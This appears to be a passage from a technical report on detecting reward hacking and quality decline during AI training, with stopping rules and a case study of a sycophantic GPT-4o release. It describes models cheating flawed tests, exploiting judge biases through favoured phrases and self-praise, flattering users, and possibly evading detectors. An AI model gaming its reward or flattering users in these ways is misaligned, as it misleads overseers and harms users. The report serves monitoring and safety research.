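The number of grades can also vary from day to day, for example when graders are on holiday. A fixed tolerance then causes more false alarms on days with few grades. The usual solution is to make the tolerance proportional to the standard error, $3\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ grades. This keeps the false alarm rate steady if the company knows $\sigma$ and the errors are roughly normal. If it estimates $\sigma$ from the same day's grades, small samples produce too many false alarms:

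| Grades that day | Tolerance if $\sigma = 10$ | False alarms with known $\sigma$ | False alarms with $\sigma$ estimated that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 0.13% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9.5 points | 0.13% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 13.4 points | 0.13% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 21.2 points | 0.13% | 10.2% |

With two grades, the estimated spread is sometimes close to zero by chance, which makes an ordinary average look extreme. Estimating $\sigma$ from several weeks of earlier grades largely solves this, but a tolerance of 21 points will still miss almost any decline that matters.

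Both problems call for a minimum sample size. To make the tolerance no larger than a loss of $\Delta$ points, the company needs

$$n \ge \left(\frac{3\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

grades, or 36 for a five-point change with $\sigma = 10$. Even then, a true change of five points has only a 50% chance of triggering the alarm that day. Raising the chance to 90% takes about 73 grades.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the minimum number of grades should depend on how rare failures are. The Drift Detection Method needs its minimum of 30 because a run of early successes gives $p_{\min} = s_{\min} = 0$, after which a single failure counts as a change. The chance that the first 30 grades are all successes is about one in 800 at a 20% failure rate but 74% at a 1% failure rate, so 30 grades is far too few when failures are that rare. A company could wait until it has enough grades to expect at least ten failures,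 which would take 1,000 grades at a 1% failure rate.

A minimum also delays the first alarm. *TrackShield* starts scoring anomalies only after it has collected a set number of normal samples, and any problem during that period can become part of the baseline. In *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026), contaminating 5% of the start-up sample raised the estimated normal rate of events to 10.48, and contaminating 10% raised it to 10.77. Detection was only slightly slower, because the simulated problem raised the rate from 10 to 40, far more than the error in the baseline. But the support company is looking for changes of a few points, and an error of half a point in its baseline can greatly change how often CUSUM raises a false alarm.

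When a day or a customer group has fewer than the minimum of 36 grades, the company should pool grades over a longer period. A group that gets one grade a day would reach 36 in just over five weeks. If the company skipped small samples instead, that group would go unmonitored, and so would the whole service if grading stopped without anyone noticing. The company should therefore set a separate alert for a shortage of grades.

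### Limiting what the baseline can absorb

A company can use a moving baseline to detect sudden changes and a frozen one to detect slow decline. The frozen baseline might be the average gap in the weeks before tuning began. If each test has an average run length of 741 days, running both could cut the average time between false alarms to about 370 days. Raising both limits from 3 to 3.2 standard errors restores the original run length but delays detection of the support agent's decline from about day 29 to day 31. Harmless changes are a bigger problem, because the frozen test will keep raising alarms after each one until someone approves a new baseline.

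If the judge changes, the company also needs a frozen copy of the old judge to tell whether a shift in scores came from the judge or from the agent. Akter and colleagues suggest this for systems that update the judge during training, but they have not tested it. It requires keeping one extra model.

Another option is to limit how far the baseline can move in total. With $w = 0.2$, the support company's baseline rises by only about 0.15 points a day, so a limit on daily movement would achieve nothing. A limit of 3 points from the last level people verified would raise an alarm on day 24 of the expected path, and a limit of 1.5 points would raise one on day 14. When the gap is steady, noise moves the baseline by only about half a point, so noise alone would rarely trigger either limit. Statisticians call a chart that compares a moving average with fixed limits an EWMA chart. Limiting total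 movement also follows AWS's advice to alert on persistent negative trends as well as on individual values that cross a threshold.

The drawback is that every large harmless shift also requires a human review. The 5-point change in the judge's scores would reach the 3-point limit in about five days, and several smaller changes could together reach it too. A decline that stops just below the limit never triggers a review, so the limit should be no larger than the movement the company is willing to leave unchecked.

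The company should then approve a new baseline only after people have graded current conversations. The decision has to depend on quality because the gap will have widened whether or not the cause was harmless. Suppose the company wants to rule out a three-point fall at the 5% level and have a 90% chance of approval when quality is unchanged. If it already knows the original quality precisely, it needs about 380 human grades, or about 110 if it combines them with the judge's scores. At 50 grades a day, collecting 110 would take a little over two days before each reset.

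Each comparison should be with the quality level from before tuning began. If the company compares only with the previous approved baseline, a two-point fall will often pass, and five such approvals would let quality drop by ten points.

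## How early detectors find the onset in controlled training runs

The detection delays calculated for the support agent all assume that its decline began on day 0. In ordinary training, people rarely measure quality, so they don't know when the decline began and can't tell whether an alarm at step 300 was prompt, late or false. Researchers therefore build training runs in which they can see the true gap, hide it from the detector, and compare the detector's estimate of the onset with the known one. They still have to decide which step counts as the onset.

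### Which step counts as the onset

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on programming problems with a flawed test program that the models could cheat in three known ways. One was to return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. They measured quality with a complete, held-out set of tests. In the main run, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

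The researchers date "sustained" hacking to step 164. From then on, at least a quarter of solutions passed the flawed tests and failed nearly all of the complete ones. Onset came about 64 steps earlier if it is defined as the peak in quality. Between those two points, the model wrote more solutions that passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete ones. The researchers' definition of hacking excludes these solutions.

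The researchers' early-warning signal looks better or worse depending on which event counts as the onset. They show the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and ask whether each is correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how. The signal is the share of solutions for which the model answers all three questions well. It crossed their threshold near step 124, 40 steps before sustained hacking but 24 steps after quality peaked, so it came too late for a team that wanted to stop at the peak. It does help forecast open cheating. Among checkpoints where under 5% of solutions were hacks, the share of hacks twenty steps later averaged 37% for those with a high signal and 5% for those with a low one.

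Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, define the onset more strictly, as the first step at which half of the sampled solutions are hacks. They collected 325 runs on programming problems and found that the onset varied even when they repeated a run with identical settings. Models that hacked more before training did not always reach the onset sooner.

The researchers then tried to predict the onset before training. Their simulator keeps three probabilities for each problem (a correct solution, a hack, or anything else) and learns from past runs how each sampled solution shifts the probabilities for all the problems. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset of a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3% over eight training set-ups. Predicting from five real runs of the same set-up gave an error of 23.5%, which shows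 how much the onset varies between runs. Both errors were zero for one set-up, probably because its runs never reached the halfway mark and were assigned the final step as their onset by convention. Without that set-up, the errors are about 13% and 27%.

### A known bias added to a clean judge

Programming problems have tests that can reveal a hack. For open-ended answers, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the gap visible by creating it themselves. Their system, CHERRL, scores each answer with an ordinary judge model and adds a bonus if a second judge finds a chosen feature:

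$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b .$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the clean score runs from 0 to 1. The agent trains on the total. The gap between the two scores is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means 20% of answers earn it. Errors by the clean judge cancel out of this gap, but they still affect any conclusion about quality.

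The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical questions. For each, they tried four biases in separate runs: particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. Six of the eight runs produced reward hacking. In the other two, the model never adopted the warm closing (instruction-following) or the rigid format (medical).

To date the onset, the researchers smooth two series over five training steps. These are the gap and the *prevalence* of the shortcut, which is the percentage of top-scoring answers that match a fixed text pattern for the feature. The onset is the first step at which both reach their thresholds. Since no threshold is obviously right, they combine three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They take the most common of the 12 resulting steps as the onset and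 also report the full range.

| Task | Bias | Onset (step) | Range over 12 pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

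Neither series measures whether the clean score has fallen, so these onsets show when a shortcut spread, not when quality declined. A shortcut can spread without quality falling below its starting level. On a medical benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without any bias scored 47.4. The model that learned the closing phrase scored 43.2 and the one that learned the favoured words scored 44.4, so both missed much of the gain from unbiased training but did not end up worse than the untrained model. The self-praising model fell to 36.1.

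The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature tends to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps. Suppose 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones contain a phrase. The odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and their ratio is 2.25. Wang and colleagues find that the model exploits features with higher ratios sooner. Their explanation is that training already reinforces whatever good answers contain, so a feature that tends to appear in them spreads before the bonus has had much effect.

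The explanation is plausible, and within each task the six runs follow the pattern exactly. But the late onsets in the medical and instruction-following tasks both come from self-praise, and something else about self-praise could be responsible. The researchers also repeated two runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the pattern held, but their figures don't support this. With the smaller bonus, the three-part format had a higher odds ratio than the medical word bias (0.88 against 0.79) but a later onset (step 316 against step 133). The larger bonus gave the same reversed order. The two runs use different tasks, which may explain the reversal, but the reversal still makes the odds ratio a doubtful guide to which of a judge's biases an agent will exploit first.

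### Dating the onset from training logs

Because the researchers knew the onset in each run, they could score detectors on finding it. They gave each detector a log of the training step, prompt, answer, rubric and total score, without the clean score or anything else that would reveal the bonus. Their own detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), is a language model with tools for reading samples, counting patterns, running short programs and recording hypotheses. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on four models, and with two simple monitors that judged the trained model's reasoning and answers one training step at a time.

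| Detector | Summed error (steps) | Summed distance outside the ranges | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Single-step monitor | 217 over three runs | 172 | 3 |
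| Single-step monitor with scores | 300 over three runs | 255 | 3 |

Guessing the same step for every run would give a summed error of at least 964, so even the weakest coding agent extracted real information from the logs. RHDA's best result is better than its total error of 120 steps suggests, because 82 of those steps come from the three-part format. That format spread so gradually that its onset varies by up to 142 steps across the 12 threshold pairs, and RHDA's answer of step 383 lies inside that range.

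RHDA's advantage over a general agent is less certain. Across six runs, Claude Code with the same underlying model had a total error 78 steps higher than RHDA's, but this was due to one run. On the instruction-following run with favoured words, Claude Code was 104 steps late and RHDA was 16 steps late. Over the other five runs, Claude Code's errors total 94 steps and RHDA's total 104.

The single-step monitors read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and all three of their misses were medical runs. The reason is clearer here, because a medical answer that ends by inviting the patient to "feel free" to ask more looks polite on its own. The phrase is suspicious only because it goes from rare to routine among high-scoring answers, and a monitor that judges each step separately can't detect that change. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the misses, since by late in training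 the shortcut was common enough to appear in many of the samples. Adding the scores to the monitor's input didn't help.

RHDA's successful searches compared answers from different stages of training:

1. Read samples from the start, middle and end of training.
2. Find a feature that is common late and rare early, such as a closing phrase.
3. Count how often it appears at several steps in between.
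4. Narrow the search to the interval where the count starts to rise.
5. Check that high-scoring answers keep the feature afterwards.

If the count rises steadily, a binary search finds the start of the rise in a 600-step run after about ten counts. Skipping the middle of the run makes the estimate unreliable. In an early trial with another model, the agent compared only the first and last steps and correctly recognised the hacking, but dated its onset to step 631 instead of step 116. Tight limits on tool calls caused similar errors in several runs.

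These results are weak evidence of how RHDA would perform as an alarm. It analyzed each log after training had finished, when the shortcut was most obvious, so an error of five steps measures how accurately it dates a past change, not how soon it would have detected one. A fair test of delay would run it at each step on only the log so far. The study also did not test for false alarms. The researchers could have used the two runs without hacking for this, but they did not give them to any detector. The other six runs all contained hacking, so a detector that reports hacking in every log would have no misses on them.

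The test covers one small model and one planted bias at a time, and most of the biases produce a phrase or layout that a program can count. A real judge has several biases at once, and an agent might exploit one that produces no such pattern. RHDA also sometimes located a change correctly but misdescribed it. It dated the warm closing to within seven steps but described the change as padding with "meta-commentary". An engineer relying on that description could correct the wrong part of the judge.

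### Estimating exploit rates while exploits are still rare

By the time CHERRL's thresholds mark an onset, at least 16% of answers earn the bonus. EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried to measure exploits much earlier, when they might appear in one in ten thousand answers or fewer. Counting them directly would take a huge number of samples, so the group used *importance sampling*, which makes the rare event more common in the sample and then adjusts the estimate to correct for this.

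The researchers start the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards an exploit, let it finish, and record whether it cheats. Each success then gets a weight according to how likely the model was to write that opening itself. With $m$ attempts, the estimated exploit rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)} ,$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model writes opening $y_i$, and $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the source of the openings writes it. Suppose an opening has a probability of 1 in 10 at the source and 1 in 100,000 in the model. Its weight is 0.0001, and if it leads to an exploit 20% of the time, it adds 0.00002 to the estimate on each average draw.

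The openings have to lead to exploits and also sound like the model's own writing. EleutherAI generated them with a copy of the model that it had fine-tuned on cheating solutions without reasoning. When this copy did reason, it still wrote much like the original but tended towards cheating.

The group tested the estimates on a 20-billion-parameter model learning to cheat on programming problems, and compared them with rates from direct sampling:

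| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The early estimates are between about 60 and 100,000 times too low, which would give false reassurance. A million training answers would contain 0.003 exploits at the first row's estimated rate, but 290 at the measured rate. The later estimates are closer, but some exceed 100%, which is impossible.

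The method missed most early exploits because they looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning in 62.5% of successful exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", and by checkpoint 44 this had fallen to 16.7%. The openings all led the model towards deliberate cheating, so they seldom reached the ordinary, careless reasoning that was producing the exploits. The formula is correct on average if the source can write every opening the model can, but a few openings with enormous weights dominate the average, and a small sample usually contains none of them.

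The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI fitted a slope to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used it to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed 10% of answers. With data up to roughly checkpoint 14, the slope ranked all six kinds that later exceeded 10% above all ten that did not. Predictions based on openings written by an unrelated model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, were no better than chance.

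That perfect score came from an easy test. Eight of the ten negative cases involved models that had never trained on exploits, and only two came from the cheating model itself, so the slope mostly had to distinguish a model learning to cheat from models learning something else. The researchers also used supervised training on examples of cheating, which gives a smoother learning curve than reinforcement learning, and they knew in advance which exploits to look for. A rising slope could be a good reason to inspect a known exploit more closely, but a low estimate isn't evidence that a run is safe.

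### Sudden and gradual onsets

Predicting from a slope also assumes that the recent trend will continue. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave an early warning against this assumption in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, diabetes treatment and a video game. For five of the rewards, larger agents did worse on the true objective, and for four of those five, performance dropped suddenly at a particular size.

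In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway and earned reward for the average speed of all vehicles. Small agents learned to merge smoothly. Agents above a certain size learned to stop on the slip road and never merge, which stranded the car's passengers but kept the average speed high because the more numerous cars on the motorway could keep moving fast. Extrapolating from the small agents' results would not have predicted this change.

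Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents by measuring how much their actions differed from a trusted agent's. Each of their three detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. Like KL divergence from a starting model, the difference in actions grows with good changes as well as bad ones.

Their jumps occur between separately trained agents of different sizes, so they don't show that quality collapses suddenly within a single run. But they mean a team can't assume a reward is safe for a large model just because a small one didn't exploit it. SimHack's predictions carried over from a small model to a larger one, though in that case both models could find the same known exploit.

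Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows that a rewarded behavior can rise suddenly during training. The company secretly rewarded a 1-billion-parameter model for using an arbitrary word, such as "silver", in short pieces of writing. The word stayed rare at first, then went from almost no answers to about half of them in roughly 20 steps. In a related test with stories about a forest, "forgotten" began in 7.8% of answers and took 11 steps to reach half, "midnight" began in 1.6% and took 18, and "copper" began in 0.3% and took 45. "Tuesday" began in 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training ended at step 100.

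The experiment doesn't fully support Prime Intellect's conclusion that no shortcut is too rare for training to find, because training can only reward a shortcut that appears in the model's answers. At 128 answers a step, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps from the start. A shortcut with a probability of one in a million would have only about a 1% chance of appearing at all in the run's 12,800 answers.

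A rise can look sudden even when the underlying growth is steady. Suppose a shortcut begins in 0.1% of answers and its odds double every three steps, roughly the pace of the more common words in that test. It appears in 3% of answers after 15 steps and 51% after 30. A straight line through the first two figures predicts only 6% at step 30. The logarithm of the odds does follow a straight line, so a team that already knows which shortcut to count could plot it and predict the rise. A team can't do this for a shortcut that nobody has noticed yet.

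CHERRL produced both fast and slow onsets. In the medical run with favoured words, the share of answers using the shortcut rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. With the three-part format, the rise from 20% to 30% took about 140 steps at each of the three bonus sizes. Wang and colleagues think the format spread slowly because it was hard for the model to write. When they asked for it directly, the model succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

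Fast and slow rises need different monitoring. Mahmoud and colleagues' checkpoints were 25 steps apart and could have missed the entire fast rise, so a team that expects a fast rise has to check more often. For a slow rise, the precision of each check matters more. The difference between 20% and 30% is only about 1.2 standard errors with 50 answers per check, but nearly three with 300.

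## Deciding when to stop, roll back or continue

Even after an early alarm, someone must decide whether to continue the run, stop it, or return to an earlier version. Stopping a healthy run wastes work and delays real improvements, while continuing a harmful one lets quality fall further.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let $p$ be the probability that quality really is falling. Let $C_s$ be the extra cost of stopping a healthy run compared with continuing it, and $C_h$ the extra cost of continuing a harmful run compared with stopping it. Stopping has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)\,C_s < p\,C_h$, which means

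$$p > \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_h}.$$

Suppose that pausing a support agent that is working well would cost the company £2,000 for a week, and another week of worsening service would cost £18,000. The company should pause the agent as soon as the probability of harm exceeds 10%, even though the agent is probably working well. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

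Converting this probability into an alarm threshold also requires an estimate of how common problems are. Suppose that before seeing today's grades, the company thinks there is a 2% chance that quality has fallen by three points and a 98% chance that it hasn't changed. Today's combined estimate from grades and judge scores has a standard error of 1.5 points. Bayes' rule then gives these thresholds:

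| Cost of continuing a harmful run, relative to stopping a healthy one | Stop if the probability of harm exceeds | Stop if estimated quality is down by |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times as high | 10% | 2.8 points |
| Equal | 50% | 4.4 points |
| One ninth as high | 90% | 6.1 points |

The usual limit of three standard errors, 4.5 points, therefore suits a company for which the two mistakes are about equally harmful. A company with more to lose from bad service should use a lower limit and accept more false alarms.

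Costs measured from different starting points can give the wrong threshold. Suppose a pause takes £9,000 of staff time and a week of bad service costs £18,000. If the company enters zero for stopping a harmful run, because that was the right decision, it calculates a threshold of $9/(9+18) = 33\%$. But it pays for the staff time whether or not the run was harmful, so stopping saves money only if $p$, the probability that the run is harmful, is above 50%. Elkan finds the same mistake in the cost table of a well-known dataset on bank loans.

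The company can also continue for one day and then decide again, instead of committing to a week. Waiting a day adds only one day's harm and brings 50 more grades, so it is reasonable to require somewhat stronger evidence before stopping today. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes how the mathematician Albert Shiryaev formalised this trade-off in the 1960s. His rule minimises the probability of a false alarm plus a fixed penalty for each day of delay. If the chance of onset is the same every day, the best rule is to stop when the probability that onset has already happened reaches a fixed level.

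For example, suppose the probability that a decline has begun is 5% tonight and the daily chance of onset is 1%. By tomorrow the probability rises to 5.95% before any new evidence. If tomorrow's grades are four times as likely under a decline as under normal service, they raise it to 20%. Stopping at 90% would keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 10% if the assumed daily chance of onset is right.

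If harm compounds, as it might when an agent's answers become training data for its successor, a fixed penalty per day of delay is too simple. For penalties that grow by a constant factor $\beta$ a day, Halme and Koivunen report that the best rule is a version of CUSUM that adds $\log\beta$ to the running sum each day. If the penalty grows by 5% a day, a CUSUM chart tuned to a shift of one standard error subtracts about 0.45 standard errors a day instead of 0.5, so slightly smaller excesses raise the sum.

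### A stopping rule based on the angle between two rewards

These calculations require an estimate of how likely harm is. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead ask how long a run can continue before harm becomes possible. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the proxy and the true reward each have a direction in which changing the frequencies raises that reward fastest.

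The angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow measures how good the proxy is. The calculation first removes any part of an arrow in a direction that no change in behaviour could follow. At 0°, the two rewards rank all possible behaviours identically. Below 90°, moving straight along the proxy's arrow also raises the true reward.

The agent can't move in that direction forever, because the frequencies have limits. For example, an action's frequency can't fall below zero. When the agent reaches a limit, it has to turn and move along the limit, and the new direction may lower the true reward while still raising the proxy.

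Suppose the agent's current direction is at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's arrow, and the true reward's arrow is at most $\theta$ from the proxy's. In the worst case the agent is moving at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ to the true reward, which falls if this exceeds 90°. The agent never has to know $\varphi$, because the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour is $\cos\varphi$ times its largest possible value. The run should therefore stop when

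$$\frac{\text{proxy gain per unit of change}}{\text{largest possible gain per unit}} < \sin\theta .$$

With a bound of 10°, the run can continue until the proxy's gain has dropped to 17% of the maximum. With 30° it must stop at 50%, and with 60° at 87%. Up to that point, no true reward within the bound can have fallen. If the proxy's gains also shrink steadily during the run, the rule stops the run at the point on the path with the highest worst-case true reward.

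The price is that the true reward may have been about to rise further. For rewards scaled to length 1, Karwowski and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the best possible behaviour is at most

$$\text{diameter} - \text{distance moved} \times \cos\theta ,$$

where the diameter is the greatest distance between any two possible behaviours. If the diameter is 10 and the agent has moved 6 units, the bound is 4.8 at 30° and 7 at 60°.

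The rule was tested in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with proxies made by mixing the true reward with a random one. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, so in about four out of five there was no fall to prevent. With the rule it never fell, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule therefore makes sense mainly where any decline would be very harmful.

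The bound on the angle has to come from outside the proxy, since the same proxy curve fits many possible true rewards. The run stops sooner than necessary if the bound is too large, and the agent can do as badly as it would with no stopping rule if the bound is too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, which is easier in a small grid than for a language model. The support company could grade the answers its agent gives now, but the angle also depends on answers the agent has not yet learned to give, and a judge is most likely to be wrong about those.

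### Choosing how hard to select among candidates

A team that writes several candidate answers and keeps the highest-scoring one can avoid some of these difficulties, because it can grade answers across the judge's whole range before deciding how many candidates to use. Khalaf and colleagues give conditions under which expected quality should change direction at most once as selection gets stronger:

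- The judge's scores are converted to percentiles, so that they are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- Stronger selection always makes a higher-scoring answer more likely relative to a lower-scoring one.
- The effect of slightly stronger selection on an answer's log-probability increases smoothly with its score.
- Quality is bounded and never negative.

These conditions are not quite enough. Suppose answers in the bottom half of the judge's ranking are worth 0, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles are worth 100, the next 9.9% are worth 0 despite their high scores, and the top 0.1% are worth 100. Best-of-$n$ satisfies every condition, but expected quality changes direction twice. It rises from 40 with one candidate to 61 with three, falls to 5 with about 45, and recovers to 63 with 1,000. For best-of-$n$, the conclusion holds if answer quality changes direction at most once as the judge's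 score rises. That is plausible for many judges, but a team should check it with grades.

The tuning method, HedgeTune, works as follows:

1. Collect answers that have both a judge score and a true quality score.
2. Convert the judge's scores to percentiles $u$ and estimate average quality $r(u)$ at each percentile.
3. Find the number of candidates at which the slope of expected quality is zero, by solving

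$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0 .$$

4. Round $n$ to a whole number.

Suppose quality is $100\,(u - u^9)$, which rises until about the 76th percentile and then drops to zero at the top. The equation gives $n = 3$, where expected quality is 50, compared with 40 for one candidate, 38 for ten and 7 for a hundred. In the earlier example with two turning points, the slope is also zero near $n = 45$, so a solver could return the worst choice instead of the best.

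A gentler alternative, soft best-of-$n$, picks among the candidates at random but favours those with higher scores. HedgeTune strengthens this preference until judge score and quality are no longer correlated among the selected answers. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the judge's scores wrong for only the top 5%. Tuned soft selection still gave about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-$n$ from around 50 candidates onwards. The method also found the peak in quality on 800 prompts with smaller judges trained on a larger model's preferences. Where a judge was wrong throughout its range, the best setting ignored its scores.

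The calibration needs enough graded answers among those with the highest scores. With 1,000 candidates, the winner usually comes from the top fraction of a percent, but a random sample of 1,000 graded answers would include only about one from the top 0.1%. A company considering strong selection should grade more high-scoring answers and repeat the calibration whenever it changes the agent or the judge.

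### Stopping after consecutive falls

A training run has no such set of options to test in advance, but a team can track an independent score as training proceeds. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple rule for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared processors. If a model's score on held-out tasks drops from one evaluation to the next $k$ times in a row, normally 2, the system ends the job, frees its processors and keeps the best saved version of the model.

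They tested it on simulations of 200 jobs each, about 80% of which were reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 60% of those, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, in line with the curves of Gao and colleagues. In the other 40%, it rose to the end. The rules had no labels showing which jobs would decline.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
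|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in held-out score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop at 65% of planned training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The false positive rate seems to include other kinds of training job, which never decline in the simulation. Otherwise, a rule that stops every reinforcement learning job would have a rate of 100%, not 64.5%. The first rule's rate is about 2.3% if only healthy reinforcement learning jobs are counted.

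The high recall also counts a job as a success no matter how late it stops. The system evaluated these jobs after every 15% of training, so the second fall normally came at least 15% of the run after the peak. At this interval the rule saved 9.9% of the planned computing, compared with 24.1% for evaluations every 5% and 0.7% for evaluations every 30%.

Noise makes $k$ hard to choose. If a model's true quality is steady and the errors in its scores are independent, every order of $k+1$ scores is equally likely, so the chance of $k$ falls in a row is $1/(k+1)!$. This is true however small the noise is.

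| $k$ | Chance of $k$ straight falls, steady quality | Chance of a false stop within ten evaluations | Jobs stopped in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Almost 100% | 127 |
| 2 | 17% | 77% | 93 |
| 3 | 4% | 23% | 57 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 4% | 2 |

About 92 of the simulated jobs really were declining, so at $k=1$ at least 35 of the 127 stops were mistakes. At $k=4$ the rule hardly ever triggered, because a job that peaks 65% of the way through has only a few evaluations left. So a larger $k$ is useful only with more frequent evaluations.

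When quality is still improving, the chance that the measured score falls anyway depends on the size of the noise. If the underlying score rises by one standard deviation of the noise between evaluations, the measured score falls once about 24% of the time and twice in a row about 1.6% of the time. If the rise is much smaller than the noise, the chances approach those in the table. Noise also interrupts the run of falling scores during a real decline, since one high score by chance resets the counter. In the simulation, where declines ranged from 0.10 to 0.30, precision and recall were both 100% at a noise level of 0.01, but 91% and 89% at 0.05, and 81% and 70% at 0.12.

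The low false positive rate therefore depends on healthy jobs improving until the end. Many real runs level off, and the rule would often stop those. That does little harm if a run has finished improving, but a lot if it was about to improve again. Zhang and colleagues have not tested the rule on real training records, and they expect more false alarms if errors persist from one evaluation to the next.

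The rule also ignores how far the score falls, so it stops a job after two tiny drops but not after one large one. The support company couldn't use it on daily estimates, because its quality declines by 0.05 points a day and each estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points. Two straight falls are therefore almost as common when quality is steady as when it is declining. CUSUM suits that case better because it adds up the size of each deviation.

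Keeping the best checkpoint limits the damage from a late alarm. The team should still test that checkpoint again on fresh data, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually an overestimate.

### Correcting a run instead of ending it

An alarm can prompt changes to training instead of a stop. Akter and colleagues used their Evaluator Stress Test this way. At each checkpoint they tested a batch of answers, and if more than 10% were flagged as gaming, they cut the scores of exploitative answers by 20%, varied the judge, removed flagged answers from the training data, or combined these measures.

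This raised the share of comparisons in which people preferred the model's answers from 52.1% to 60.4%. Without the detector, extra computing raised it to only 54.2% and extra filtering to only 53.8%, so roughly six of the eight percentage points gained appear to come from acting on the alarms. The correlation between judge and human scores was 0.82 with the changes and 0.61 without them.

It is less clear which action helped. The score penalty alone reached 60.4% in one comparison, while the penalty and filtering together reached only 57.6% in another. Yet removing filtering from the full system made almost no difference. A team could reasonably copy the overall approach but should test the individual actions itself.

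The gain also shrank from 8.3 points to 5.2 when the researchers raised the threshold for flagging an answer to 0.8. The higher threshold made flags more precise but missed more gaming. Missed gaming apparently did more harm than false flags here, which favours a lower threshold. In video games and simulated robots, a combination of interventions reduced reward hacking by 54.6% but lowered performance by 9.1%.

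The 10% trigger needs a large enough batch. The test wrongly flags about 6.2% of honest answers, so a batch of 50 with no gaming has about a 9% chance of having more than 10% of its answers flagged. With 500 answers, that chance is well under 1%. Penalizing flagged answers also risks training the model to evade the detector.

### The April 2025 release of GPT-4o

The evidence for a decision may be good metrics and a few people's concerns. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a decision made on such evidence about GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. An update made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

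The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before release, the company had these signals:

| Evidence | Result |
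|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B tests with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The experts had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It released the update because the user results were positive, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

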